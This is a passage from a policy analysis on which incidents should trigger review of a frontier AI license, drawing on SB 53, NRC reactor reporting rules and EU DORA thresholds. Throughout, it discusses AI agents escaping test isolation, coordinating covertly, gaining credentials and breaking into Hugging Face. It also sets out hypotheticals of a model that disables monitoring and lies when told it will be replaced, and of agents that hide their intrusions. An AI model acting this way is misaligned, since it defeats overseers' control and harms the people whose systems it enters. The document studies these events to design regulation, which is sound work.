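New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closer to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes both as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it. If New York's amended act and the Illinois law also require an injury before a loss of control counts, they would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face either. Similar frameworks can still differ on this point, and the FRONTIER Act shows that a difference of five or six words would be enough to change whether such an attack counts.

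These state definitions may not last. According to the Canary Institute, the FRONTIER Act would override all three states' laws on incident reporting. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on it since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Even without the act, a federal definition could replace California's in practice, because SB 53 allows OES to let developers comply by following a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter.

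OpenAI has also changed its position. It opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it publicly called for California to strengthen SB 53, as Mission Local reports. This weakens the claim that developers could not accept a broader reporting duty. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a broader review trigger, because a company may be willing to file more reports if those reports can't lead to the loss of its license.

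### Whether events during testing should count

Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behavior to measure it. Suppose a tester tells a model that the company will soon replace it, and leaves a dummy monitoring tool within its reach. The model switches the tool off and gives a false account of what it did. The test has succeeded in showing the developer a dangerous behavior. If every such result put the license at risk, developers would have a strong reason to write gentler tests, and both they and the authority would know less about the models.

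One answer is to exclude structured testing, as another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), does. Depending on how courts read that phrase, the exclusion could cover the attack on Hugging Face, because ExploitGym was a structured test with set tasks and an automatic scorer. An exclusion that broad seems mistaken. Developers often test their most capable models before release and without the usual safeguards, so an escape during a test can be more dangerous than one by a public product.

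SB 53 exempts an incident during an evaluation from reporting only if it involves deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit. If a model escaped during a test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it. Some descriptions suggest a much broader exception, such as Mission Local's, which says the law covers certain incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The legislature clearly had internal use of models in mind, because each report must state whether the incident involved it.

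The exception still has a gap. Suppose the model in the example switches off the dummy tool, then finds the company's real monitoring system and disables that too, hiding what it has done. Read literally, SB 53 would exempt this, because the test was designed to elicit this behavior and it happened in the context of the test. The FRONTIER Act copies the exception, though under that act the developer would probably have to report the event as a loss of control anyway.

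A better rule would depend on where the effects occur. It would exempt anything a model does inside the test environment, including to the dummy tool, but count anything it does to a real system outside, whether that system belongs to the developer or to someone else. Developers could still run hard tests and provoke as much bad behavior as they liked, as long as the environment contained the model. The rule would also have counted the escape of OpenAI's agents to the internet on May 26. Developers would have to record each test's boundary before running it, so that they couldn't later redraw it to include whatever the model had reached.

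### The cases for narrow and broad triggers

The best argument for a narrow trigger is that a license needs a stable legal basis, because a developer may spend billions of dollars on the assumption that it can release what it trains. SB 53's categories on weights and loss of control require an injury, and the developer and the authority can usually agree on whether one has occurred, even if they disagree about its cause. Without that requirement, "loss of control" could cover both an agent that attacks another company and one that downloads a software manual through a faulty network setting.

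The number of cases supports this argument. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, California alleges 80 or more losses of control, of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If all 80 or more met the FRONTIER Act's definition, using that definition as a trigger would have required a separate review for each. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. OpenAI is partly defending itself, but if its claim is true, a broad trigger would keep every licensee under review almost permanently.

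Supporters of broad triggers can answer that 53 or more undisclosed losses of control are a reason for a broader rule, and that SB 53's clear line excluded the most important event since the law took effect. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's first AI safety bill, compared the problem to national security, telling Mission Local that governments respond better to an attack if they have planned for it. Singer and colleagues expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, and conclude that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about them. They also warn that responding too early may entrench ineffective policies, so their case is stronger for broad reporting than for broad review.

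The state has sources of information other than the incident reports SB 53 requires. Large developers must send OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Attorney General can issue subpoenas. Subpoenas may not have worked well in 2026. In a lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered them with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If these allegations are even roughly right, an investigation after the fact is a poor substitute for a duty to report each event as it happens.

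The Canary Institute supports the FRONTIER Act's broad definition but raises a problem with making developers report every escape. Reports could fall because models stop trying to escape or because they try only when nobody is watching, and either would look like progress from outside. Developers can train only against misbehavior they detect, so pressure to reduce reports may favor the second result. This risk seems real but hard to estimate, and it would be greater if each report put the license in question.

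For a reporting threshold, the case for a broad definition is stronger. An office can read 80 short reports, and under the FRONTIER Act's definition it would have learned of the May incidents. For a license review, neither definition works well as written. SB 53's would not have triggered a review of the attack on Hugging Face, while the FRONTIER Act's would trigger one for an escape that an engineer stopped within minutes. A rule limited to stolen weights and to losses of control that affect other people's systems would fall between the two. It would have covered the attack by July 11 and the takeover of the German wiki two months earlier. It would have missed the May 26 escape, unless the agents also interfered with someone else's computers that day.

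A legislature will probably need to revise whatever definition of a serious incident it chooses. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Nobody has a standing duty to propose changes to the definition of a critical safety incident. A licensing statute could from the start require regular recommendations on which incidents should trigger a review.

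## Defining the trigger by failed safeguards: reportable events at US reactors

Under SB 53, a developer usually has to report an escaped model only after it injures someone. The operator of a US nuclear reactor has to report much earlier. If an inspection shows that the backup generators might not have run long enough in a power cut, the operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even if the power never went out.

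Two federal rules define these reportable events. Section 50.72 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires notice by telephone within hours, and section 50.73 requires a written report within 60 days. Both define events mostly by the state of the plant. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online copy of section 50.72, mentions injury only twice. It requires operators to report sending a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital, and it lists a death on site as an example of an event that might lead to a press release.

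These rules set the threshold for reporting an event, while separate procedures govern inspections and sanctions. But a drafter could use the same method to define what triggers a license review.

### Five kinds of reportable event

The most urgent kind of reportable event is a declared emergency. Each reactor's emergency plan has four classes of emergency, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", and the operator must notify the NRC after declaring any of them. A fire that seriously hampers the people running the plant would normally lead the operator to declare an emergency.

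An operator must also report when it starts a shutdown that the license requires. A reactor's license includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run and how long important equipment may be out of service. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, a 2013 guidance document usually cited as NUREG-1022, describes a battery charger that failed a test while the reactor was at full power. The specifications allowed two hours for repairs. When the two hours ran out, the staff began to reduce power, which had fallen to 96% by the time the charger was working again. The operator had to phone the NRC because a required shutdown had begun, but it did not have to file a written report under this category because the shutdown was never completed.

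The third category is a seriously degraded safety barrier. A reactor's principal barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment structure. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, Supplement 2 (2024), which updates part of NUREG-1022, describes a reactor where inspectors found failed fuel in 136 of 157 assemblies. Debris had worn holes, mostly the size of a pinhole, through the cladding of about 300 rods, although only 6 to 12 failures had been projected. The event was reportable because there were far more failures than expected.

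An operator must also report an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety, which roughly means a dangerous state that the plant's safety analysis did not cover. For example, reactors have duplicate sets of shutdown equipment, called trains, separated by fire barriers. The operator must report missing barriers if the trains lack the required separation, but not if the fire wrap is missing from only one train and another is properly protected elsewhere.

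The last category is a condition that could have prevented a safety function. The rules name four such functions: shutting the reactor down safely, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) gives the example of an annual inspection that found damaged bearings on both emergency diesel generators. The generators had been running before the inspection, but there was reasonable doubt that they could have run for as long as an emergency might require.

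The words "could have prevented" leave room for speculation, and commenters on the 2000 rule wanted to replace them with "is preventing", but the NRC refused. A condition is reportable if the safety function could have failed had the plant needed it that day, but the operator doesn't have to assume a further random failure. This limit is useful for near misses because the operator considers the plant as it was and adds only the emergency that the equipment was there to handle.

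### Why the NRC can list conditions

The NRC can write rules like these because the license and safety analysis already set out what each important system is for and when it counts as out of service. In one NRC example, the specifications allowed a standby component to be out of service for seven days. A routine test showed that the component did not work, and the operator traced the fault to a maintenance mistake 30 days earlier. The event was reportable because the component had been out of service for longer than allowed, even though nobody had known about the fault. Nobody had to estimate how dangerous it was.

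Other categories still depend heavily on judgment. The rules don't define "seriously degraded" or "significantly degrades", and the NRC explains both through examples in its guidance. One commenter on the draft of the 2000 rule complained that operators should not need more than 100 pages of guidance to understand it. The NRC replied that no rule could be precise enough to cover every situation. Its policy since 1983 has been that operators should report when in doubt. That policy works well for a reporting threshold because an unnecessary report is a fairly small burden, but it would be much harder to defend for a license review.

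### How the NRC has narrowed the list

By the late 1990s the NRC had concluded that operators were reporting too many events of little importance. The 2000 rule removed several kinds:

- conditions outside the plant's design basis, unless they were serious enough to fit another category;
- late tests of equipment that turned out to work;
- breaches of purely administrative specifications;
- conditions that had not existed at any time in the previous three years.

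The NRC used to require operators to report whenever "any engineered safety feature" activated, but plants applied that label differently. Several did not apply it to their emergency diesel generators, which matter a great deal, while most applied it to minor ventilation systems. The NRC replaced the label with a list of named systems that it considered highly significant to risk. AI developers could easily describe similar safeguards differently too, so a licensing authority should probably name the safeguards itself.

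The 2000 rule also added a category of written report for any single cause that could have disabled two or more trains in different systems. The NRC had first proposed that operators report any badly degraded component if the same problem might affect similar ones. Operators objected that they would have to screen every component failure, and the NRC narrowed the proposal. Operators or their organizations wrote 26 of the 27 comment letters, but the NRC did not accept everything they wanted. It still required them to report the failure of an emergency cooling system even when other systems could have done the same job.

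The 2024 supplement narrowed the categories for degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions by excluding normal, expected wear, as well as shared dependencies that are a natural consequence of the approved design. The NRC issued it as a quick answer to some of the concerns behind the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2018 petition to change section 50.72. The supplement also changed when an event counts as discovered. Under the 2013 guidance, this was generally when a technician saw the problem, though operators could take time to evaluate a hidden fault. Under the supplement, if the seriousness of a condition isn't readily apparent, discovery happens only when the evaluation is complete.

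The NRC wanted fewer reports that operators would later withdraw. In one of its examples, tests at a reactor suggested 12 possible fuel leaks in addition to four confirmed ones. Further analysis found that the 12 were false readings, and the event was not reportable. That change would be risky in an AI license. OpenAI's responders found an administrator-level compromise by July 5, but the company did not connect its agents to Hugging Face until July 20. A developer in that position could argue that it had discovered nothing reportable until its evaluation ended. The supplement says only that the evaluation effort should match the potential safety significance, so an AI version would need a fixed limit.

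More changes to section 50.72 are likely. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued in May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that by February 2026 the agency had merged its project on nonemergency reports into a wider rule on licensing and oversight, and planned to publish the final rule on the November 23 deadline. In March, NRC officials said they were on target to meet that deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The rule has since fallen behind. As of September 1, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed September 14 for the proposed rule and March 31, 2027 for the final rule.

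The text of section 50.72 in force on July 9, 2026 had not changed since March 2023. Unless the NRC moved much faster than it had planned, the order had not changed the section by December 2026. It is unclear how far the new rule will go, but the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* states that the purpose of the earlier project was to amend section 50.72.

### Sample clauses for a frontier AI license

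A frontier AI license could name at least four safeguards: isolation of test environments, monitoring of models, security of model weights, and protections on released products. Each clause below describes a condition that would open a review. The time limits are illustrations, and the authority would set the real ones in each license.

The clause on isolation borrows the idea of a permitted outage:

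> A model in training or under test can reach a network or computer outside the boundary that the licensee recorded for that run, and the licensee neither closes the gap nor stops the run within one hour of the gap opening.

The hour starts when the gap opens, even if nobody notices it until later, as with the reactor component that had been broken for 30 days. The clause mentions training because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training runs. An hour may be too long for fast agents, so this clause should not replace a separate trigger for intrusions into other people's systems.

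Monitoring is better suited to the "could have prevented" wording:

> For more than 24 hours, the licensee's monitoring could not have detected a model leaving its boundary, or could not have alerted anyone with authority to stop the run.

The second half matters because a detector is of little use if its alerts go to people who can't act on them. The clause applies even if no model tried to leave during those 24 hours.

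For weights, the clause should cover both a theft and an opening for one:

> An unauthorized person or model copies a frontier model's weights out of secure storage, or the protections named in the license fail in a way that would have allowed such copying for more than one hour.

Release safeguards, such as filters that block help with weapons, need a performance standard because none of them works every time:

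> The licensee releases a model without a safeguard named in the license, or such a safeguard falls below the success rate set in the license and the licensee neither restores it nor withdraws the affected service within three days.

The authority would also want something like the unanalyzed condition, since the first four clauses cover only failures that somebody foresaw:

> The licensee learns that an assumption in its approved safety analysis is false and that the error significantly weakens a safeguard named in the license.

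This last clause is the vaguest. Lawyers would argue over "significantly", as reactor operators have, so the clause would need a published list of examples from the start.

### How the clauses would apply to Hugging Face

The table shows when OpenAI would have met each clause, had it held a license in these terms.

| Clause | When OpenAI would have met it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the package service, and the gap apparently stayed open until July |
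| Monitoring | Late May, arguably | A team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who responded on July 5 did not know about the board |
| Weight security | Unknown | Agents gained administrator credentials in June and control of a cloud cluster on July 19, but it is not established whether either would have let them copy weights |
| Release safeguards | Probably never | OpenAI ran the tests without these safeguards on purpose and did not intend to release the research model |
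| False assumption | Late May, if the safety analysis assumed that agents worked alone | Agents were coordinating through the message board |

Three of the five clauses could have been triggered about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though only the isolation clause leaves little room for argument. The weight security clause is useful because it would have required OpenAI to find out whether its credentials and clusters gave access to weights.

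Reactor operators need not report that a safety system activated during a test if the activation was part of the planned sequence. OpenAI could not have relied on a similar exemption for the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in was not part of the planned ExploitGym test.

The clauses would not have guaranteed an earlier review, because someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognize the condition and report it. They might also have triggered too many reviews. The one-hour limit would screen out the overnight download of a software manual, which an engineer stopped within ten minutes. It is unclear how many of the 80 or more losses of control alleged by California were short enough to be screened out.

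### Are AI safeguards well enough understood?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has specified or measured AI safeguards the way engineers have specified and measured reactor systems. A reactor's specifications set a maximum leak rate for the containment, which engineers can test, but there is no comparable number for how well a test environment contains a model. Unlike a reactor component, a model can also search for ways around a safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did when they found gaps in their isolation. The authority may therefore learn little from a measurement made with one model about how the safeguard will perform against the next.

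Before granting a license, the authority could require the developer to name its safeguards, explain what each is meant to prevent, describe how it will test them, and propose a time limit for repairs. Once the authority had approved these terms, it could recognize a departure from them even if it was unsure how strong the safeguard had been. When OpenAI's staff let testing resume in July, they had no license terms by which to judge whether an administrator-level compromise was serious enough to keep it on hold.

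Reactor rules also took a long time to reach their present form. The NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines* page lists five revisions and supplements to NUREG-1022 between 1998 and 2024. In 2000 the NRC continued to require plants to report accidental activations of safety systems, partly because it needed the data to estimate how reliable the equipment was. Equipment may respond differently to an unplanned demand than to a scheduled test. Reports of failed AI safeguards could gradually supply similar data on how reliable those safeguards are.

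This reply seems strong for isolation and weight security, where the main question is whether a model or a person could get past the safeguard. It is weaker for monitoring, because a developer can't easily count the behavior its monitors miss. It is weakest for release safeguards, because a success rate depends on which attacks the testers try, and users will soon try others. The authority would also have to stop developers from proposing terms so modest that they could never breach them, which requires staff who understand the safeguards about as well as the developers do. If the authority lacks such staff, it could start by letting only the isolation and weight security clauses trigger reviews and using the monitoring and release clauses as reporting thresholds.

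## Combining several criteria into one threshold: major incidents in EU financial rules

A definition that uses only one test, such as injuries, dollar losses or failed barriers, can miss an event that is moderately bad in several ways. Suppose a model gets into two companies' servers, goes unnoticed for three days, and leaves each company with a $400,000 repair bill. Nobody is hurt, and the total cost is less than a thousandth of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Lowering the dollar threshold enough to catch this event would also catch many expensive accidents that reveal little about the model. A legislature could instead set several modest thresholds and count how many an event meets.

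EU financial rules already combine several criteria into one threshold. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, covers 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers and crypto-asset service providers. These firms must report every "major" incident in their information and communication technology. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which incidents are major. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for banking, insurance and securities markets drafted it. Their *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2023) says the reports are meant to inform or trigger supervisory action, including measures against the firm concerned. But DORA's definition is only a reporting threshold, and a major incident does not automatically put a bank's license under review.

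### How DORA decides that an incident is major

An incident can be major only if it affects a critical service. It does so if it affects a system that supports one of the firm's critical or important functions, affects a financial service that requires authorization or is supervised, or involves a successful, malicious and unauthorized intrusion into the firm's systems. The incident must also meet at least two of the six thresholds below, except that an intrusion that may lead to data loss needs to meet only one. An incident meets a threshold if it meets any one item in that row.

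| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart that the firm has identified as important to its business objectives or to the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or actual or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
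| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more EU member states |
| Data losses | Loss of the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, if this harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses to the firm that exceed, or are likely to exceed, €100,000 |

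If a bank's payment app fails for three hours and 12% of its users can't pay, the outage is major because the app is a critical service and the outage meets the thresholds for clients and duration. If the same fault lasts 90 minutes, it meets only the client threshold, and the bank need not report it unless it meets a second one. A single newspaper article could be enough for that. If the bank's system for booking staff training fails for a week at a cost of €200,000, the failure meets two thresholds but isn't major, because no critical service depends on the system.

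The regulation treats intrusions separately because they may meet few of the thresholds at first. The European Commission explains in the preamble that an intrusion's consequences can be serious even when nobody yet knows what they are, and that malicious intrusions into systems that support critical functions should always count as major. The articles are broader, since an intrusion into any of the firm's systems can be major by itself if it may lead to data loss.

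If an AI license used the word "malicious", a lawyer could argue that an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face was unauthorized but not malicious. No human directed the agents that broke in, and Hugging Face's chief executive doubted that OpenAI had acted with malice. An AI version of the criterion should require only that the access was unauthorized.

### Counting repeated incidents as one

A firm must also treat small incidents as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. It must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest firms are exempt. The reasoning is that repeated failures with a single cause can reveal weak risk management even when none is serious alone.

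For example, a faulty update might cause an 80-minute outage at a bank in March and another in June, each costing €60,000. Neither outage passes the duration or cost threshold. Together they come to 160 minutes of downtime and €120,000, so if both affected a critical service, the bank has one major incident to report. This assumes the bank should add the two downtimes together, which the regulation does not explicitly say.

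The EU's rule for recurring incidents under the NIS2 Directive also requires two incidents within six months with the same apparent root cause, but it adds up only their financial losses (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). DORA's version suits AI better, because a model can escape repeatedly while causing almost no financial loss.

Aggregation might also help an authority handle the many events that a broad definition would cover. If the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges had only a handful of causes, the authority could review those causes instead of reviewing dozens of events one by one.

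### The earlier two-level method

Payment firms had followed a different method since 2018, under guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA). Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, reprinted the revised version in *Application of the EBA Guidelines (EBA/GL/2021/03) on Major Incident Reporting under PSD2* (2021). The revised guidelines had eight criteria, some with a lower and a higher level. An incident was major if it reached the higher level on one criterion or the lower level on three. For instance, an outage reached the lower level if it affected more than 10% of a firm's users for over an hour, and the higher level if it affected more than 25%.

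Under the old guidelines, one very bad result could make an incident major. An outage that hit 30% of users was major, however little it cost. DORA requires such an outage to meet a second threshold too. By contrast, a security breach can be enough by itself to make an incident major under DORA. The guidelines gave breaches only a lower level, so the incident also had to meet other criteria.

The method changed partly because DORA covers many more kinds of firm. The ESAs wanted one simple set of criteria for all of them, and they preferred a combination because the criteria depend on one another. Their 2023 draft had three primary and four secondary criteria, and an incident was major if it met two primary criteria, or one primary and two secondary. AFME, a trade association for Europe's financial markets, objected that this lost the link to critical and important functions in DORA's own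 definition. Under the final regulation, an incident can be major only if it affects a critical service. The regulation also raised some thresholds, including those for affected clients, from 50,000 to 100,000, and affected counterparts, from 10% to 30%.

The EBA had already begun to give intrusions more weight. After studying more than 6,000 incident reports from 2018 and 2019, it concluded that it was receiving too many reports of minor operational failures and missing some important security incidents. It proposed a new criterion, "breach of security measures", but many firms called this too broad. The EBA decided against limiting the criterion to intentional breaches because the motive is often unclear at the start of an incident. It settled on malicious actions that compromise network or information systems, which still requires some judgment about motive.

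### What firms reported in the first year

The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year, or 0.18 per firm. Banks accounted for more than 60% of them, an average of 0.57 per bank. The count excludes about 15% of reported incidents because firms had not submitted final reports on them by February 5, 2026.

Firms usually classified an incident as major because of its duration or the number of clients and transactions affected. About 16% of incidents qualified at least partly because of reputational impact, and about 10% were cybersecurity incidents. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and half had reported costs of less than €1,000.

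The effects may have been small because the thresholds are too low, or because firms detected and contained serious problems quickly. The ESAs lean toward the second explanation, but they also describe the data as uneven, and the totals are consistent with both. It is also unclear whether the new method reduced reporting, because the EBA's 6,000 reports came only from payment firms over two years, and one incident could produce three reports.

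The totals also depend on how regulators count, because each firm hit by a shared failure must report it if it is major for that firm. Small banks often share infrastructure, so one fault can produce dozens of reports. A failed storage component in the EU's central payment system in February 2025 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April caused visible peaks in reports.

DORA's threshold seems much more reasonable for reporting than for license reviews, where it would probably be too low. If every major incident had triggered a review, the average bank would have faced one about every 21 months, often over an outage that affected few people.

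### A draft for frontier AI

An AI version could use the same structure, with loss of control as the precondition:

> The authority must open a review if a licensee loses control of a frontier model and the event meets at least three of the six thresholds.

The thresholds in the table and the two incidents are illustrative. In the first incident, an agent under test gets onto the internet and uses weak login pages to enter the systems of three online shops in three countries. It reads some wholesale prices and does nothing else. The developer notices after 30 hours, and the shops spend $200,000 on checks and repairs.

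In the second, an agent breaks into one hospital's records system. It copies the files of 4,000 patients and switches off the developer's monitoring to hide what it is doing. An engineer notices after 20 hours, and the cleanup costs $600,000.

| Criterion | Threshold | Online shops | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside systems entered | Systems of at least two outside organizations | 3 organizations: yes | 1 organization: no |
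| Time before detection | More than 24 hours | 30 hours: yes | 20 hours: no |
| Sensitive data reached | Private records of more than 1,000 people | None: no | 4,000 people: yes |
| Safeguards defeated | At least two safeguards named in the license | Isolation: no | Isolation and monitoring: yes |
| Jurisdictions affected | At least three countries | 3 countries: yes | 1 country: no |
| Cost | More than $1 million in total | $200,000: no | $600,000: no |
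| **Result** | **At least three thresholds** | **Three: review** | **Two: no review** |

The shops incident narrowly qualifies for a review, and the hospital incident narrowly misses. If the drafter had set the detection limit at 18 hours instead of 24, the hospital incident would have met a third threshold and triggered a review. At 36 hours, the shops incident would have met only two thresholds and would not have triggered a review. On the present evidence, 24 hours would be hard to defend over either alternative.

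Counting thresholds also gives too much weight to how widespread the shops incident was. The agent entered three organizations that happened to be in three countries, so one fact met two thresholds. Such overlap is common, because an incident that affects more organizations will usually cross more borders and cost more. A drafter could merge the two criteria or require that at least one of the three thresholds concern data or safeguards.

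The cost criterion deliberately differs from DORA's, which counts only the reporting firm's costs. That makes sense for a bank whose own systems have failed. But when a model breaks into someone else's systems, the victim may bear most of the cost, so an AI rule should count the victim's costs too. There is also less reason to use percentages. DORA uses them so that one rule can fit both small and large firms, but the harm to a hospital does not depend on the size of the company that developed the model.

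### Where the count can go wrong

In the first hours after the hospital incident, the developer might know that its monitoring was off but not that the agent had copied any records, so it would count one threshold as met instead of two. DORA lets firms use estimates, and its cost threshold covers likely losses as well as actual ones. This helps because firms must send a first notice within a day of becoming aware of an incident. The EBA's guidelines also called for payment firms to keep reassessing an incident and to reclassify it up or down as they learned more.

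Some criteria remain hard to apply even when firms can use estimates. The European Banking Federation warned the EBA in its *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines on major incident* that economic impact can be hard to provide. Even among final reports under DORA, about 15% left the cost field blank and almost 40% gave no costs, although firms are supposed to include staff time spent on the incident. The ESAs suspect that some firms filled in the form incorrectly. BVI (2023), a German fund industry association, noted that the reputation criterion mixes things that have already happened, such as media coverage, with a firm's own predictions about losing clients.

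For a license review, the authority could presume that an event has met a threshold if the developer can't show otherwise within, say, seven days. This would reward developers for keeping good logs. It would sometimes be unfair to a developer facing a difficult investigation, but it would only trigger a review, and the developer could still keep its license.

A developer could report one long incident as several short ones, each below the threshold. DORA's basic definition makes this harder because it treats "a series of linked events" as a single incident, and the rule on recurring incidents covers many of the cases that definition misses. The ESAs report no deliberate splitting in 2025, but their aggregated data would be unlikely to reveal it.

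The phrase "same apparent root cause" is the weak point, because the developer is the first to judge the cause. It could attribute one escape to a faulty network setting and the next to a leaked password, even if both happened because it had trained the model to keep trying when blocked. An AI rule should therefore combine incidents that involve the same model or the same safeguard, whatever the technical fault. It should also specify how to combine them. Adding up organizations, records and costs makes sense, but for detection time the longest single delay is probably more informative than the total.

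**Size and behavior.** Most people would find the hospital incident more alarming than the shops incident, because the agent took patient records and disabled the monitor meant to catch it. But five of the six criteria measure how far an event spread, how long it lasted or how much it affected. Only the criterion on safeguards captures much about the model's behavior, and it treats a monitor that broke down by chance the same as one the agent switched off.

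A drafter could give the behavior criterion more points, but the points would be as arbitrary as the thresholds. It seems better to copy DORA's treatment of intrusions and let certain conduct trigger a review by itself. If any unauthorized entry into an outside system were enough, both invented incidents would qualify. A narrower rule could require that the model also disable monitoring or hide what it did, which would cover the hospital incident but not the one involving the shops. The separate trigger for stolen weights would still be needed, since a theft might meet none of the six thresholds on the day it happens.

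The count would still be useful for events that fit no such exception. Suppose an agent enters no outside system but spends four days unnoticed in the developer's own network, gets past two safeguards, and reads the personnel files of 2,000 employees. It meets three thresholds, and a review would be reasonable.

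## Scoring near misses by how close they came to disaster

Counting the thresholds an event meets measures how far it spread and how long it lasted, but an authority may also want to know how close it came to something much worse. An agent that slips onto the internet for two hours and questions a chatbot would meet few thresholds. The event would still be alarming if the agent stayed off a hospital's servers only because it didn't try to reach them.

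Nuclear engineers measure how close an event came to disaster with accident precursor analysis. They take the failures that occurred as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. A licensing authority could open a review whenever that probability exceeds a set threshold, or it could use the scores only to decide which near misses to examine first. For AI, the case for ranking near misses is currently much stronger than the case for a numerical trigger.

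### How the NRC calculates a score

The NRC runs the best-known version, the Accident Sequence Precursor program. In 1978, a review group recommended that analysts study possible precursors as they appeared. The NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor core, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

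The disaster is always core damage. For each plant, the NRC has a computer model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the core, with a probability for each failure. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that analysts modify this model to match the event. Anything that failed during the event gets a failure probability of 1, while the remaining safeguards keep their estimated chances of failing.

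Some events could start an accident by themselves, such as a storm that cuts a plant off from the grid. For these, the NRC calculates a conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

> CCDP = P(core damage | the starting event happened, and the equipment that failed had failed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the storm strikes and one of the plant's two diesel generators does not start. Suppose also that the other generator has a 0.02 chance of failing, a backup cooling pump has a 0.05 chance of failing, and the staff have a 0.2 chance of not restoring power in time. If core damage requires all three failures, and they are independent, the CCDP is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A real model adds up the probabilities of many such sequences.

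At other times equipment is broken but nothing happens that would have required it. The NRC then calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP):

> ΔCDP = P(core damage during the outage, with the equipment broken) − P(core damage over the same period, with the equipment in its normal state)

A generator that was broken for three months therefore scores higher than one that was broken for three days, even if the plant never needed either. If a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while equipment is broken, analysts calculate both figures and use the higher one.

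An event is a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The cut-off for a precursor is often higher for events that start with a shutdown, because the NRC does not want to count routine shutdowns. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The event scored 6 in a million, below the plant's cut-off of 18 in a million for such events, so it was not a precursor.

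The program also looks for failures that overlap. In one NRC example, a generator fails its monthly test and is found to have been broken since the previous test. The other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, so the plant had neither generator during that time. Each outage might look minor if reported separately. An AI authority would also need to check for overlap between, say, a gap in a network barrier and a week in which alerts went to an engineer who was on leave.

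Most events are never scored. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 165 event reports, of which reviewers screened out 141 using a list of qualitative criteria. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that no operator had reported in writing. An AI authority with a similar filter would not have to calculate a score every time a model briefly reached the wrong network.

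### What the scores have found

The NRC counted 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2023. Of these, 41 happened before 1980, 12 in the 1980s and three in the 1990s. The last, at the Davis-Besse reactor in 2002, scored 0.006. The list excludes Three Mile Island because the core there was actually damaged.

The highest score, 0.4, went to a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables, and one of the reactors lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Staff cooled it with other pumps. The next highest score, 0.3, went to a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco, where faulty instruments led operators to believe that a steam generator had enough water while it was drying out.

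Adding up the scores gives a rough check on the method. The scores of the 41 significant precursors before 1980 total about 1.0, so if every score were right, we would expect about one core damage accident in that period. There was one, at Three Mile Island. The scores of the 16 precursors since then total only about 0.06, and US commercial reactors have had no more such accidents. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A single accident would be unsurprising even if the true total were a few times higher or lower, two events account for 0.7 of the 1.0, and the NRC calculated the early scores after it knew about the accident.

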